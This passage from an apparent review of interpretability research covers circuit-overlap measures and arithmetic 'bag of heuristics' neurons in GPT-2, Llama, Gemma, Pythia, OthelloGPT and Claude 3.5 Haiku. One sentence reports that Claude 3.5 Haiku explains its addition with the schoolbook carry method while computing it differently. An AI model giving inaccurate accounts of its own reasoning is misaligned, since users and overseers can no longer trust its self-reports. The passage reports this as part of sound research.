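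Keeping only the most important 2% of heads at each stage leaves 25 heads that are in both circuits. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head are only in the first circuit, and the three content gatherers are only in the second. The two circuits therefore contain 32 different heads, for a Jaccard index of 25/32, or 0.78. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads out of 384 would share about two heads and have an index near 0.04.

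### Repairing one circuit with the other

GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three colours in it, but chose the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so their signal did not help the mover heads select the right one.

Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model still got every example right that it had got right before. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

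The experimenters had to specify which colours were wrong, so the model could not have made this repair by itself. A head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will also, unsurprisingly, help when it is made to attend to the wrong answers. The effect of the inhibition heads is more informative, because they work mainly by changing what the mover heads do. After the intervention, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the circuit for names.

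So heads that suppress and copy names can do the same with colours, which suggests that they are not content-specific. This is better evidence of a general procedure than the 78% figure, since it shows what the shared heads do. But the procedure only chooses among words in the text, without working out who did what to whom. To continue "Robert gave a ring to", the circuit only has to find the name that occurs once. It would presumably also answer "Matthew" after "Robert stole a ring from", although Matthew's role is then quite different.

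### Other pairs of tasks

Some tasks share few components. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuit for indirect objects with one for the greater-than task, in which a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. They found essentially no overlap in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the greater-than circuit had 18 components, of which three were also in the circuit for indirect objects and four in the one for Colored Objects. A fourth task, naming the capital of a country, used 16 components, four of which were in the circuits for both indirect objects and Colored Objects. All four were mover heads, so the model seems to find the capital by a different method but output it using components that those two tasks also use.

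The original result also weakened in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each of the two original tasks and found five in common in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the top ten heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 XL did the same job in Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, but ranked outside the top ten for that task. An overlap of zero can therefore result from the researcher's choice of cutoff.

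Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) studied tasks that are more obviously alike. They found that GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 7B continue sequences of numerals, number words and months using circuits that partly overlap across the three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuits transferred only partly from one kind of sequence to another.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*The Same But Different*, 2025) gave the indirect-object task to BLOOM, a small multilingual model, in English and Chinese. They recorded how often each head was active in each language, and the two sets of frequencies had a correlation of 0.72. Using path patching, they then found that most of the heads also had the same function in both languages. They saw the same steps in two separate models, one trained on English and one on Chinese. This is the kind of evidence needed to show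 that training reliably produces certain components, though two models are very few.

Zhang and colleagues also used an unrelated English past-tense task as a control. Its correlation with the English indirect-object task was 0.48, lower than 0.72 but far from zero. They suspected that some heads are important for many tasks. If so, part of the overlap between any two tasks doesn't depend on how similar they are.

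### How much overlap to expect by chance

The simplest baseline is the overlap between two random circuits, which depends on their size, as the examples in the first section showed. Suppose each contains a fraction p of the model's parts. A given part is in both circuits with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p², since adding p and p counts the shared parts twice. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

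p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For two randomly chosen circuits that each contain 10% of the parts, the expected intersection over union is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. For circuits that each contain 1%, it is about 0.005. When the circuits contain different fractions of the parts, p and q, the formula is pq/(p + q − pq).

This baseline unrealistically assumes that every component is equally likely to be in a circuit. An MLP block processes everything at its layer, while a single attention head does much less, so almost any task may need most of the MLP blocks. An overlap above this baseline is therefore not random, but it doesn't show that the two tasks have anything in common that other tasks lack.

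### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that earlier studies did not establish whether tasks share a component because they use the same algorithm or because the component is necessary for every task. To find out, they compared tasks that should have little in common: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with up to 4 billion parameters.

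For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much patching each part of the model would change the answer, then kept the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this for components and separately for MLP neurons, using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a part's activity between two inputs by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that part, but they estimate the sensitivity differently.

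They then measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and recorded how far accuracy on that task fell, then subtracted the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If accuracy fell by 60 percentage points in the first case and by an average of 58 in the second, the specificity gap would be 2 points. The table reports the median for consistency and means for the other measures.

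| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Overlap between tasks | 0.56 | About 0.38 | Near 0 for most pairs | Near 0 for most pairs |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Under EAP-IG, the average pair of tasks had an overlap of 0.56, about ten times what the formula predicts. But ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit, so the shared components matter mostly for tasks in general. The results were similar when Li and Subramani replaced each component's activity with its average instead of setting it to zero.

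MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, but they make up over 90% of its EAP-IG circuits. Picking 22 of these 26 blocks at random for each task would give an average index of about 0.73, compared with 0.05 for picking 22 at random from all 234 components. The actual values for the two Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for logical expressions and indirect objects were identical in at least one comparison, which reflects the size of the components more than any similarity between the tasks.

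In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker that begins every text, which may mean it did very little. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as digits in addition and names in the indirect-object task. A general-purpose component might behave this way, but Li and Subramani did not establish what the head does with the information.

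Component-level circuits usually don't pick out anything specific to one task, but addition was an exception. A further test used stricter circuits, limited to components that were important for every example, and separated the components each pair of circuits shared from those in only one of them. Ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, the shared components mattered most, and ablating the task-specific ones generally did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the task they were specific to.

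### What the neuron results mean

Neurons appear to give the opposite result, since the circuits of different tasks hardly overlap and ablating them does much more specific damage. This does not show that the models use narrow rules, because systematicity does not require addition and science questions to share anything except perhaps some basic machinery, and no two of the six tasks are related in the way that "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are. The closest pair, the easy and hard ARC questions, did share many neurons, with an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56.

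An overlap near zero can also be above chance. By Li and Subramani's counts for Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for addition has 851 of the model's 239,616 neurons, and the other circuits have 2,438 on average. They share 25 neurons, compared with about 9 expected for random circuits of those sizes. For the questions about colours, the overlap is 200 neurons, compared with 35 expected by chance. A few shared neurons can still be worth studying, and later experiments on addition concern a set of 28.

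The low consistency is hard to interpret because it would be low under both schemes. A task's circuit leaves out any part that is important in less than half of the examples. In the language of 450 sentences from the previous section, each of the ten names and five verbs occurs in a fifth of the sentences. Even if the network had a perfect symbol for every word, the circuit would therefore exclude all 15 symbols and keep only the roles and the combining rule. It would also exclude every piece of the middle scheme, because each is used in only 2% of the sentences.

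Something like this may have happened with indirect objects. Ablating the neurons in that task's circuit left accuracy unchanged, but the neuron circuits contain no attention heads, and the GPT-2 work suggests that heads perform much of the computation for this task. Li and Subramani also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, though only in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples again had no effect, but ablating the top features for each individual example made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples. Either a network with a separate symbol for each name or one with narrow rules could produce that result.

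Features did not otherwise solve the problem. They were about as specific as neurons and somewhat more consistent (17.3% compared with 9.4% in the same model), but much less consistent than components, which were above 90%.

The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of only 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method thus altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so an overlap figure from one method can't be compared directly with a figure from another.

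Treating low specificity as a defect assumes that tasks ought to have distinct circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that training may instead produce general operations that many tasks use, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the text, so they do not conclude that the sharing is an illusion. These operations could help models handle new situations. The suggestion is reasonable and fits what Merullo and colleagues found when they redirected the inhibition heads. But a classical symbol system and a bag of heuristics would both need general-purpose components to read the input and produce an answer, so the existence of such components favours neither account.

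### Running one task on another task's circuit

Researchers can also test whether the circuit for one task can perform another. They give the model the second task, leave the first task's circuit intact, and replace the activity of everything outside it with activity from an altered input. They score the result with the faithfulness measure described earlier.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used both this test and the overlap index. Neuroscientists have argued that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and other kinds of thought. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five about using language to reason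 or recall facts, including indirect objects, Colored Objects and greater-than. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, then compared the circuits' edges, the connections between components.

The median overlap between two tasks was 0.11. Pairs of formal tasks had a median of 0.15, barely higher than the 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task. By this measure, there was no distinct network for the form of language.

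Hanna and colleagues found that nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance. Even related circuits could have figures this low, because the circuits were very small. The one for subject–verb agreement had 0.71% of the model's edges on average, and the one for Colored Objects had 3.00%. By the formula above, two random circuits of those sizes would have an index of about 0.006. If the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, the index would still be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24.

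The cross-task test showed a grouping that did not appear in the overlap index. Circuits for both formal and functional tasks performed other tasks of their own type better than tasks of the other type. In the version published a year later, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task needs all of them.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, suggest why the overlap between two circuits may not predict how well one performs the other's task. A small number of edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, but the index counts every edge equally. For example, two circuits of 100 edges with only ten in common have an index of 10/190, or about 0.05, but one might still perform the other's task reasonably well if those ten edges carry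 most of the information.

Their own experiments controlled for vocabulary more carefully. In three separate tasks, five models had to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", calculate "two times one plus three", and write "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it. The circuits for the two calculations were relatively similar, even though the expressions shared no symbols or words. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for writing it in words were less alike, even though the input was the same. The models therefore seem to have some machinery for calculation that doesn't depend on how the numbers are written. This overlap is more relevant to systematicity than overlap between unrelated tasks, because anyone who can add 2 and 3 can normally also add "two" and "three" if they know the words.

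Kisako and colleagues also tested whether models use the same circuit to find the structure of a sentence and of an arithmetic expression. In "6 + 2 * 5", the model had to identify "2 * 5" as the part to calculate first. The circuits for arithmetic structure were poor at finding sentence structure, and vice versa. More surprisingly, the circuit for calculation could not fully identify what to calculate first. They raise the possibility that the models use a bag of heuristics instead of calculating step by step. If so, the shared circuit for numerals and number words might be made of narrow rules.

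How well a circuit performs on another task also depends on its size. When Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% of edges for every task, a circuit for spelling out expressions could also do calculations reasonably well in one model. In Qwen3-8B, circuits just large enough for their own task transferred less, particularly the spelling circuits. The researchers suspect that the larger circuits contained extra edges that spelling did not require, so a circuit may succeed at another task because it is larger than its own task needs.

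### Different circuits for the same task

Low overlap can also be misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words were. The model read five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words, and the first five again, and then had to repeat the sixth. The task does not depend on what the words mean or how often they occur. They grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, for 75 circuits in total.

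Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which looks like evidence of components specialized for rare or common words. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the overlap index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 across them, a small but statistically reliable difference. The low overlap within bands is more striking. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.385 means that each shares only about 56% of its edges with the other, even though the task, the method and the kind of words were the same.

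Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by taking the edges present in all five conditions and adding back those found in only one, such as those specific to rare words. The added edges weren't specialised. On average, they improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. Only 1% to 2% of these condition-specific edges appeared in all three extractions. In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most conditions was enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Swapping internal states between bands also left the computation intact.

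They call this "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. If several edges can carry the same information, the method has to discard some of them, and which ones it keeps may depend on small differences in the input. The same tests did detect a difference when one existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablation had shown that the two rules used different components, the circuits differed in both edges and performance. A second language task, subject–verb agreement, gave results much like those for copying. The researchers did not test whether rare and common words use different features inside the same components.

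Pooling examples can cause the opposite problem when a model performs a task in several ways, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out.

According to that 2026 paper, averaging over all the examples can merge separate mechanisms into one circuit and hide the differences between them. By sorting the examples into groups first, its method found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for problems with three operands, which also worked for two, and another for problems with two operands, which did not work for three.

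### How to read an overlap figure

An overlap figure therefore has to be compared with both a floor and a ceiling. In the largest Pythia model, the circuits had 2.8% of the edges, so the floor, the overlap between random circuits, would be about 0.014. The ceiling would be about 0.385, the overlap between repeated circuits for the same task. An index of 0.3 between two tasks in that model would be close to the most anyone could expect. The ceiling will be different for other models and methods, so researchers would have to measure it each time. They would also have to measure the overlap between unrelated tasks, because the floor for random circuits is too low when every task needs the same MLP blocks.

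Even a well-calibrated figure depends on which tasks the researcher compares. In the middle scheme for the language of 450 sentences, each piece joins a name, a verb and a role. If one task covers the 45 sentences in which John does something and another covers the 45 in which Mary does, each task needs 50 pieces, with five for the person who acts (one per verb) and 45 for the nine people acted upon (five each). The tasks share 40 of the 60 pieces they use between them, so the index is 0.67. If one task instead covers all the sentences with "loves" and the other all those with "hates", each needs 20 pieces, none of them shared, and the index is 0.

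Under the symbol scheme, the index would be 1 for the first pair of tasks. For the second it would be 13/15, or 0.87, because the tasks share ten names, two roles and the combining rule, and differ only in the verb. Comparing "loves" with "hates" would therefore separate the two schemes clearly, but comparing John with Mary would not, because it would show heavy sharing under both. If one MLP block held all the pieces or all the symbols, however, counting components would give an index of 1 in every case.

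With suitable controls, a high overlap can show that a model does not use entirely separate components for each task, which counts against the list, the most extreme bag of heuristics. A low overlap is weaker evidence, since redundant parts can produce it even when the computation is the same. Neither result shows whether a shared part is general. The shared circuit for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" could be a procedure for arithmetic or a large set of neurons that each recognise a few answers. Researchers have to examine the neurons themselves to find out which. Whether overlap predicts a model's accuracy is a separate question.

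## Neurons that follow narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025, first posted in October 2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined individual neurons that models use for arithmetic. They found that these neurons work much more like a large set of narrow rules than like a general procedure. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and their experiments are still the strongest evidence for that account.

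Arithmetic is a hard case for that account. Children learn a short procedure for adding numbers of any length, in which they line up the digits, add each column and carry. If a language model applied rules to symbols in any task, arithmetic would be a natural place to find them.

### The arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had special training in arithmetic. With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B answers 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions correctly, while Pythia-6.9B answers 30% and 4%. Most of the detailed results concern Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token and so never receives the separate digits. Each problem therefore has four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", and the answer is a single token.

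They found the circuit by patching. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If that part matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. They combined the two changes into one number:

effect = ½ × (rise in P(38) / old P(38) + fall in P(158) / new P(158))

For example, if the probability of 38 rises from 1% to 3% and that of 158 falls from 90% to 60%, the two terms are 2 and 0.5, and the effect is 1.25.

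Few attention heads had much effect. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads were used in all four operations. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operation, and the third copies the second number. They do this whatever the numbers are, so this part of the circuit is not content-specific. The MLP blocks do the remaining computation. Probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggested that the later blocks produce the answer. The whole circuit had a faithfulness of 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the operation.

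Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in those later blocks individually. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness. (The score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so a circuit that narrowly prefers a wrong answer can still do well. It measures how strongly the circuit supports the right answer, not how often it gives it.)

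### How small boosts add up to 158

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers gave the model problems with every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 and plotted the neuron's activity as a map. They also calculated which numbers the neuron's output makes more likely. Many of the maps had recognisable patterns, such as a diagonal band or a grid.

Several such neurons respond to "226 − 68 =". In the first MLP block, neurons respond to properties of a single number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. In layer 17, a neuron responds when the second number is between 5 and 25 more than a multiple of 50, such as 68, which is 18 more than 50. This neuron does not favour a particular answer but seems to provide information for later layers. A neuron in layer 24 responds when the result, here 158, is between 150 and 180, and raises the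 logits of the numbers in that range. One in layer 30 does the same for results that end in 8.

The last two rules leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates. Nikankin and colleagues found an addition neuron that follows a rule for results with a 5 in the tens place, and applying that rule too would leave only 158. Suppose for simplicity that each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that satisfies it.

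| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 226 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule boosts several numbers, but 158 is the only one that all three boost. In the model, the boosts are unequal and come from many more neurons, some of which boost the wrong numbers for a given problem.

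Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by five types of rule. Range rules concern a number or result within certain limits, modulo rules concern remainders, such as results divisible by 8, and pattern rules concern particular digits. A fourth type covers problems in which both numbers are the same. The fifth, found only in division, covers small sets of unrelated results.

A program matched neurons to rules. For example, 4,216 subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 have a result between 150 and 180. The program took the 4,216 problems on which a neuron contributed most to the right answer, and counted the neuron as following the rule if at least 60% of them had a result in that range. It matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the program tried a great many rules and accepted rather loose matches. The experiments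 in which Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons are better evidence.

### Removing the rules

In one experiment, all the neurons that followed a given rule were switched off, and the model was tested on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy averaged 95% before the ablation. Afterwards, averaged over the rules, it was as follows:

| Operation | Problems the rule applies to | Other problems |
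|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

If the model had a general procedure for addition, damaging it should harm sums of all kinds, not mainly those whose results fall between 150 and 180. But the model still solved more than half of the problems to which the missing rule applied. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons do not respond to every problem they should, and each problem depends on several rules, so the remaining rules still favour the right answer.

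The other experiment removed several rules at once. For each problem, the researchers used only the numbers and the correct result to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy almost to zero. The test is demanding because the researchers had to predict from the rules which neurons each problem needed before switching any off.

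The model's mistakes also fit this account, though less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had thought the model might lack suitable rules for them. However, those neurons gave the right answer a weaker total boost. The difference in boost was small, so it probably explains only some of the errors.

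Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules were a stage on the way to a general procedure. They examined copies of Pythia from different points in its training, starting with the earliest one that was reasonably good at arithmetic. The rules accumulated gradually, without the abrupt change seen in grokking, and removing them was as harmful in the early copies as in the later ones. But Pythia never became very good at arithmetic, so it may be a poor guide to what a better model learns.

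Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits. People chose the types of rule by looking at the maps, so the sorting picks out patterns that people can easily describe, and the remaining neurons may follow patterns that nobody has recognised. The models also receive each number as a single token, whereas the school method needs separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

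### Legal moves in Othello

An earlier result came from OthelloGPT, a small eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from move lists of random games, without ever receiving the board or the rules. In Othello, a player places a piece on an empty square to trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces change sides. Other researchers had shown that probes could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's activity, and that changing this internal board changed the moves it predicted, but not how the network computes the board state.

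*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post by four researchers in a training programme led by Neel Nanda, describes one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. Another neuron blocks it if B4 is empty. The same rule could apply elsewhere on the board, but the neuron works only on these squares. It is sometimes wrong because it does not check whose pieces are on B4 and C4, and later layers then have to correct the error.

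The network computes which moves are legal in a similar way. In total, 1,036 arrangements of pieces on specific squares make a move legal. The researchers looked for neurons that respond almost only to a group of arrangements that permit the same move. Neurons in just three layers covered 75% of the arrangements, or 91% with a looser standard. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5%, while the probabilities of other moves barely changed. In the last layer, the neurons instead lowered the probability of moves that were already too likely.

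This closely resembles the middle scheme for the language of 450 sentences, with a square in place of a role. A line of trapped pieces on the fourth row shares no neurons with the same line on the fifth, just as "John as the one who loves" has nothing to do with "John as the one who is loved". Yet the network's first choice is an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times. Enough narrow rules can therefore produce nearly perfect behaviour, although the researchers could not rule out that the network also has a single compact method.

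### Comparing lengths and weights

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for something rather different in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The obvious method is to convert both lengths to the same unit. The models did well when the lengths were very different and badly when they were similar.

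Taking base-10 logarithms turns the problem into an addition. The logarithm of 110 is 1.96 higher than that of 1.2, and the logarithm of the unit's size is 2 lower for centimetres than for metres. The total is −0.04, so 110 cm is slightly shorter than 1.2 m. Sasaki and colleagues used different descriptions of the question to try to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer. The table gives the share of the variation in one model's preferences that each description explained for metric lengths. Close comparisons are those with a total between −0.2 and 0.2, meaning that neither length is more than about 1.6 times the other.

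| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| The exact difference in numerals and in units | 71% | 6% |
| The two lengths on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| The exact total | 69% | 2% |

The crudest information, which numeral is larger and which unit is smaller, gives the best predictions. But a model that relied on these two cues alone would get some comparisons wrong. Both 110 cm and 130 cm have a larger numeral and a smaller unit than 1.2 m, but only 130 cm is longer, so the model would get one of them wrong.

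Sasaki and colleagues also looked for directions inside the models that represent these quantities, then replaced the activity along them with activity from other questions. Replacing activity along the directions for the differences in numerals and in units steered the answer more reliably than doing so for the two lengths on a common scale. This suggests that the models compare numerals with numerals and units with units. However, a model that made both comparisons exactly and added the results would always be right, so only the errors and the success of the crude cues show that the method is a shortcut.

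Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. They note that Nikankin and colleagues instead define heuristics by what individual neurons respond to. The cue "the left numeral is larger" applies to any two numbers with any units, whereas a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is content-specific. The study by Sasaki and colleagues shows that a method can be general but unreliable, so it is weak evidence for a bag of heuristics in the sense of many rules for particular inputs.

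### The same rules in symbols, words and code

Narrow rules can serve more than one task, which makes them harder to tell apart from reusable symbols. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation are unique to it, and therefore treat the operations as four circuits. But they also report an average overlap index of 0.54 between two operations. With 3,200 neurons per operation, this means that two operations share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set. The 45% seems to describe the two sets combined, not either one alone. Random sets of that size would have an overlap index below 0.01, so the operations share far more neurons than expected by chance.

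Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the neurons are also used when the same problem is written in different ways. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems, and separately identified the most important neurons in the later layers for each version. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three. Their method suggests that they selected the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, in which case the 784 are about a quarter of the neurons selected for each version. Three random selections of that size would share about one neuron. The overlap was greatest when they compared only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared.

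They then ran two tests of what the shared neurons do. In the keep-only test, they fixed all neurons in the later layers except the shared ones at their average activity. Faithfulness for addition and subtraction approached that of the whole model as the shared set grew to about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. It improved more slowly for multiplication and division. In the knockout test, they removed only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly, whereas removing the same number of random neurons made little difference. Neither test changed the attention heads or earlier layers, so the results cover only the last part of the calculation.

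Although different versions of a problem shared neurons, the models were not equally good at every version. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of a set of multiplications when they were written in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one version but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

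They conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state, not from a separate circuit for each version. The first half of this seems right, but the repair is weaker evidence than it appears. By the later layers, the successful run already contains the answer, and these neurons write it into the stream, so copying their activity may only transfer the finished answer. That would show that the versions express answers in a common way, but not that they calculate them in the same way.

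The rules themselves give more direct evidence. Naganna and colleagues repeated the sorting for each version and found that the shared neurons tended to keep the same families of rules, such as rules about the range of the result. The families assigned to a neuron in two versions had an average overlap of 0.75. Only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three versions, though the figure for addition was 54%, compared with 5% expected by chance. The families are also broad. A neuron that favoured results between 150 and 180 in symbols and between 240 and 270 in code would count as consistent, so the figures may overstate how stable the rules are.

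### An addition table outside arithmetic

Such reuse also occurs among features in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path approximates the sum, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating another for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activating another for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model gives the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This mismatch is a further reason not to rely on a system's descriptions of its own methods.

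The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table, and it is active even in texts that contain no written sums. One is a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. If an observation starts at minute 6, the model has to predict that it will end at minute 45. Another is a list of references that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model uses the same feature to predict the year. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

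The model can also use the output of such a feature for different purposes. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the answer 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate step to 27. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* makes the stronger claim that neurons in Llama form a single addition module that the model uses for many tasks.

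### Whether a narrow rule can count as a symbol-like part

Fodor and Pylyshyn required a part to make roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. The feature for 6 and 9 meets this condition well, since it contributes a final 5 to a sum, a time and a date. The model's abilities with symbols and with references share this feature, so damaging it should harm both. If the model had a separate set of rules for each, it could lose one ability and keep the other. It looks very unlikely that these models are lists of separate abilities.

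A system can use a lookup table and still have symbols. Children who learn the school method also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and a classical machine that adds would need a similar table. The school method is general because it uses the same entry in every column, for example for the units of 36 + 59 and the tens of 62 + 91. In Claude, the feature concerns last digits, and an approximate path handles the rest. Removing the entry for 6 and 9 from the school method would make both sums go wrong, whereas removing Claude's feature should affect only the first. The feature would then resemble the piece for John as the one who loves, which is reusable in many places but only in one role. Neurons for results between 150 and 180 are even less like the school method, which has no corresponding step.

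A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises a subtler objection. A circuit that adds in parallel also consists of many small local checks, and nobody who looked at them one by one would see an algorithm. The comment proposes asking instead whether a short description could generate the whole set of rules. If it could, the heuristics might together be an algorithm that the network runs in parallel. One reason to expect this is that the network has only eight layers, while replaying an Othello game move by move could take 60 steps, as another comment points out.

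The objection is a fair warning against judging a system by its smallest parts, but having a short description is too weak a test for symbols. The middle scheme, with a piece for every combination of a name, a verb and a role, also has a short description, yet it fails the test with the new name Ruth. The regularity would be in the description, and nothing in the network would extend it to a new case. OthelloGPT could be described as applying the same rule on every row, but each row still needed its own neurons, which training had to produce separately.

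It is also uncertain whether the arithmetic neurons calculate the answer or pass it on. A neuron in layer 24 can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if its input already depends on the difference between the two numbers. Other researchers have proposed that models represent numbers by periodic features, somewhat like the hands of several clocks, and add by combining them. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Their ablations do not show how large a part these features play, because removing a neuron that passes on an answer can do as much harm as removing one that helps to calculate it. Probe results suggest that the calculation is gradual. For problems in symbols, Naganna and colleagues could read the right answer from Llama-3-8B more than half the time at layer 19, but did not reach 92% until layer 29.

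Current evidence suggests that the model shares parts across tasks but doesn't follow a general procedure, because the shared parts apply narrow rules. The same neurons work for symbols, words and code, so an earlier step must convert these inputs into a common form. That step may be more symbol-like than the rules that follow it. The clearest candidates for it so far are the three attention heads that copy the two numbers and the operation, regardless of which numbers and operation they are.

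## Moving internal states from one task to another

To test whether a model puts different inputs into a common form, researchers can move an internal state from one task into another. If the model uses the same procedure for both tasks, the state should still work in the second task, and the researchers should be able to predict the resulting answer.

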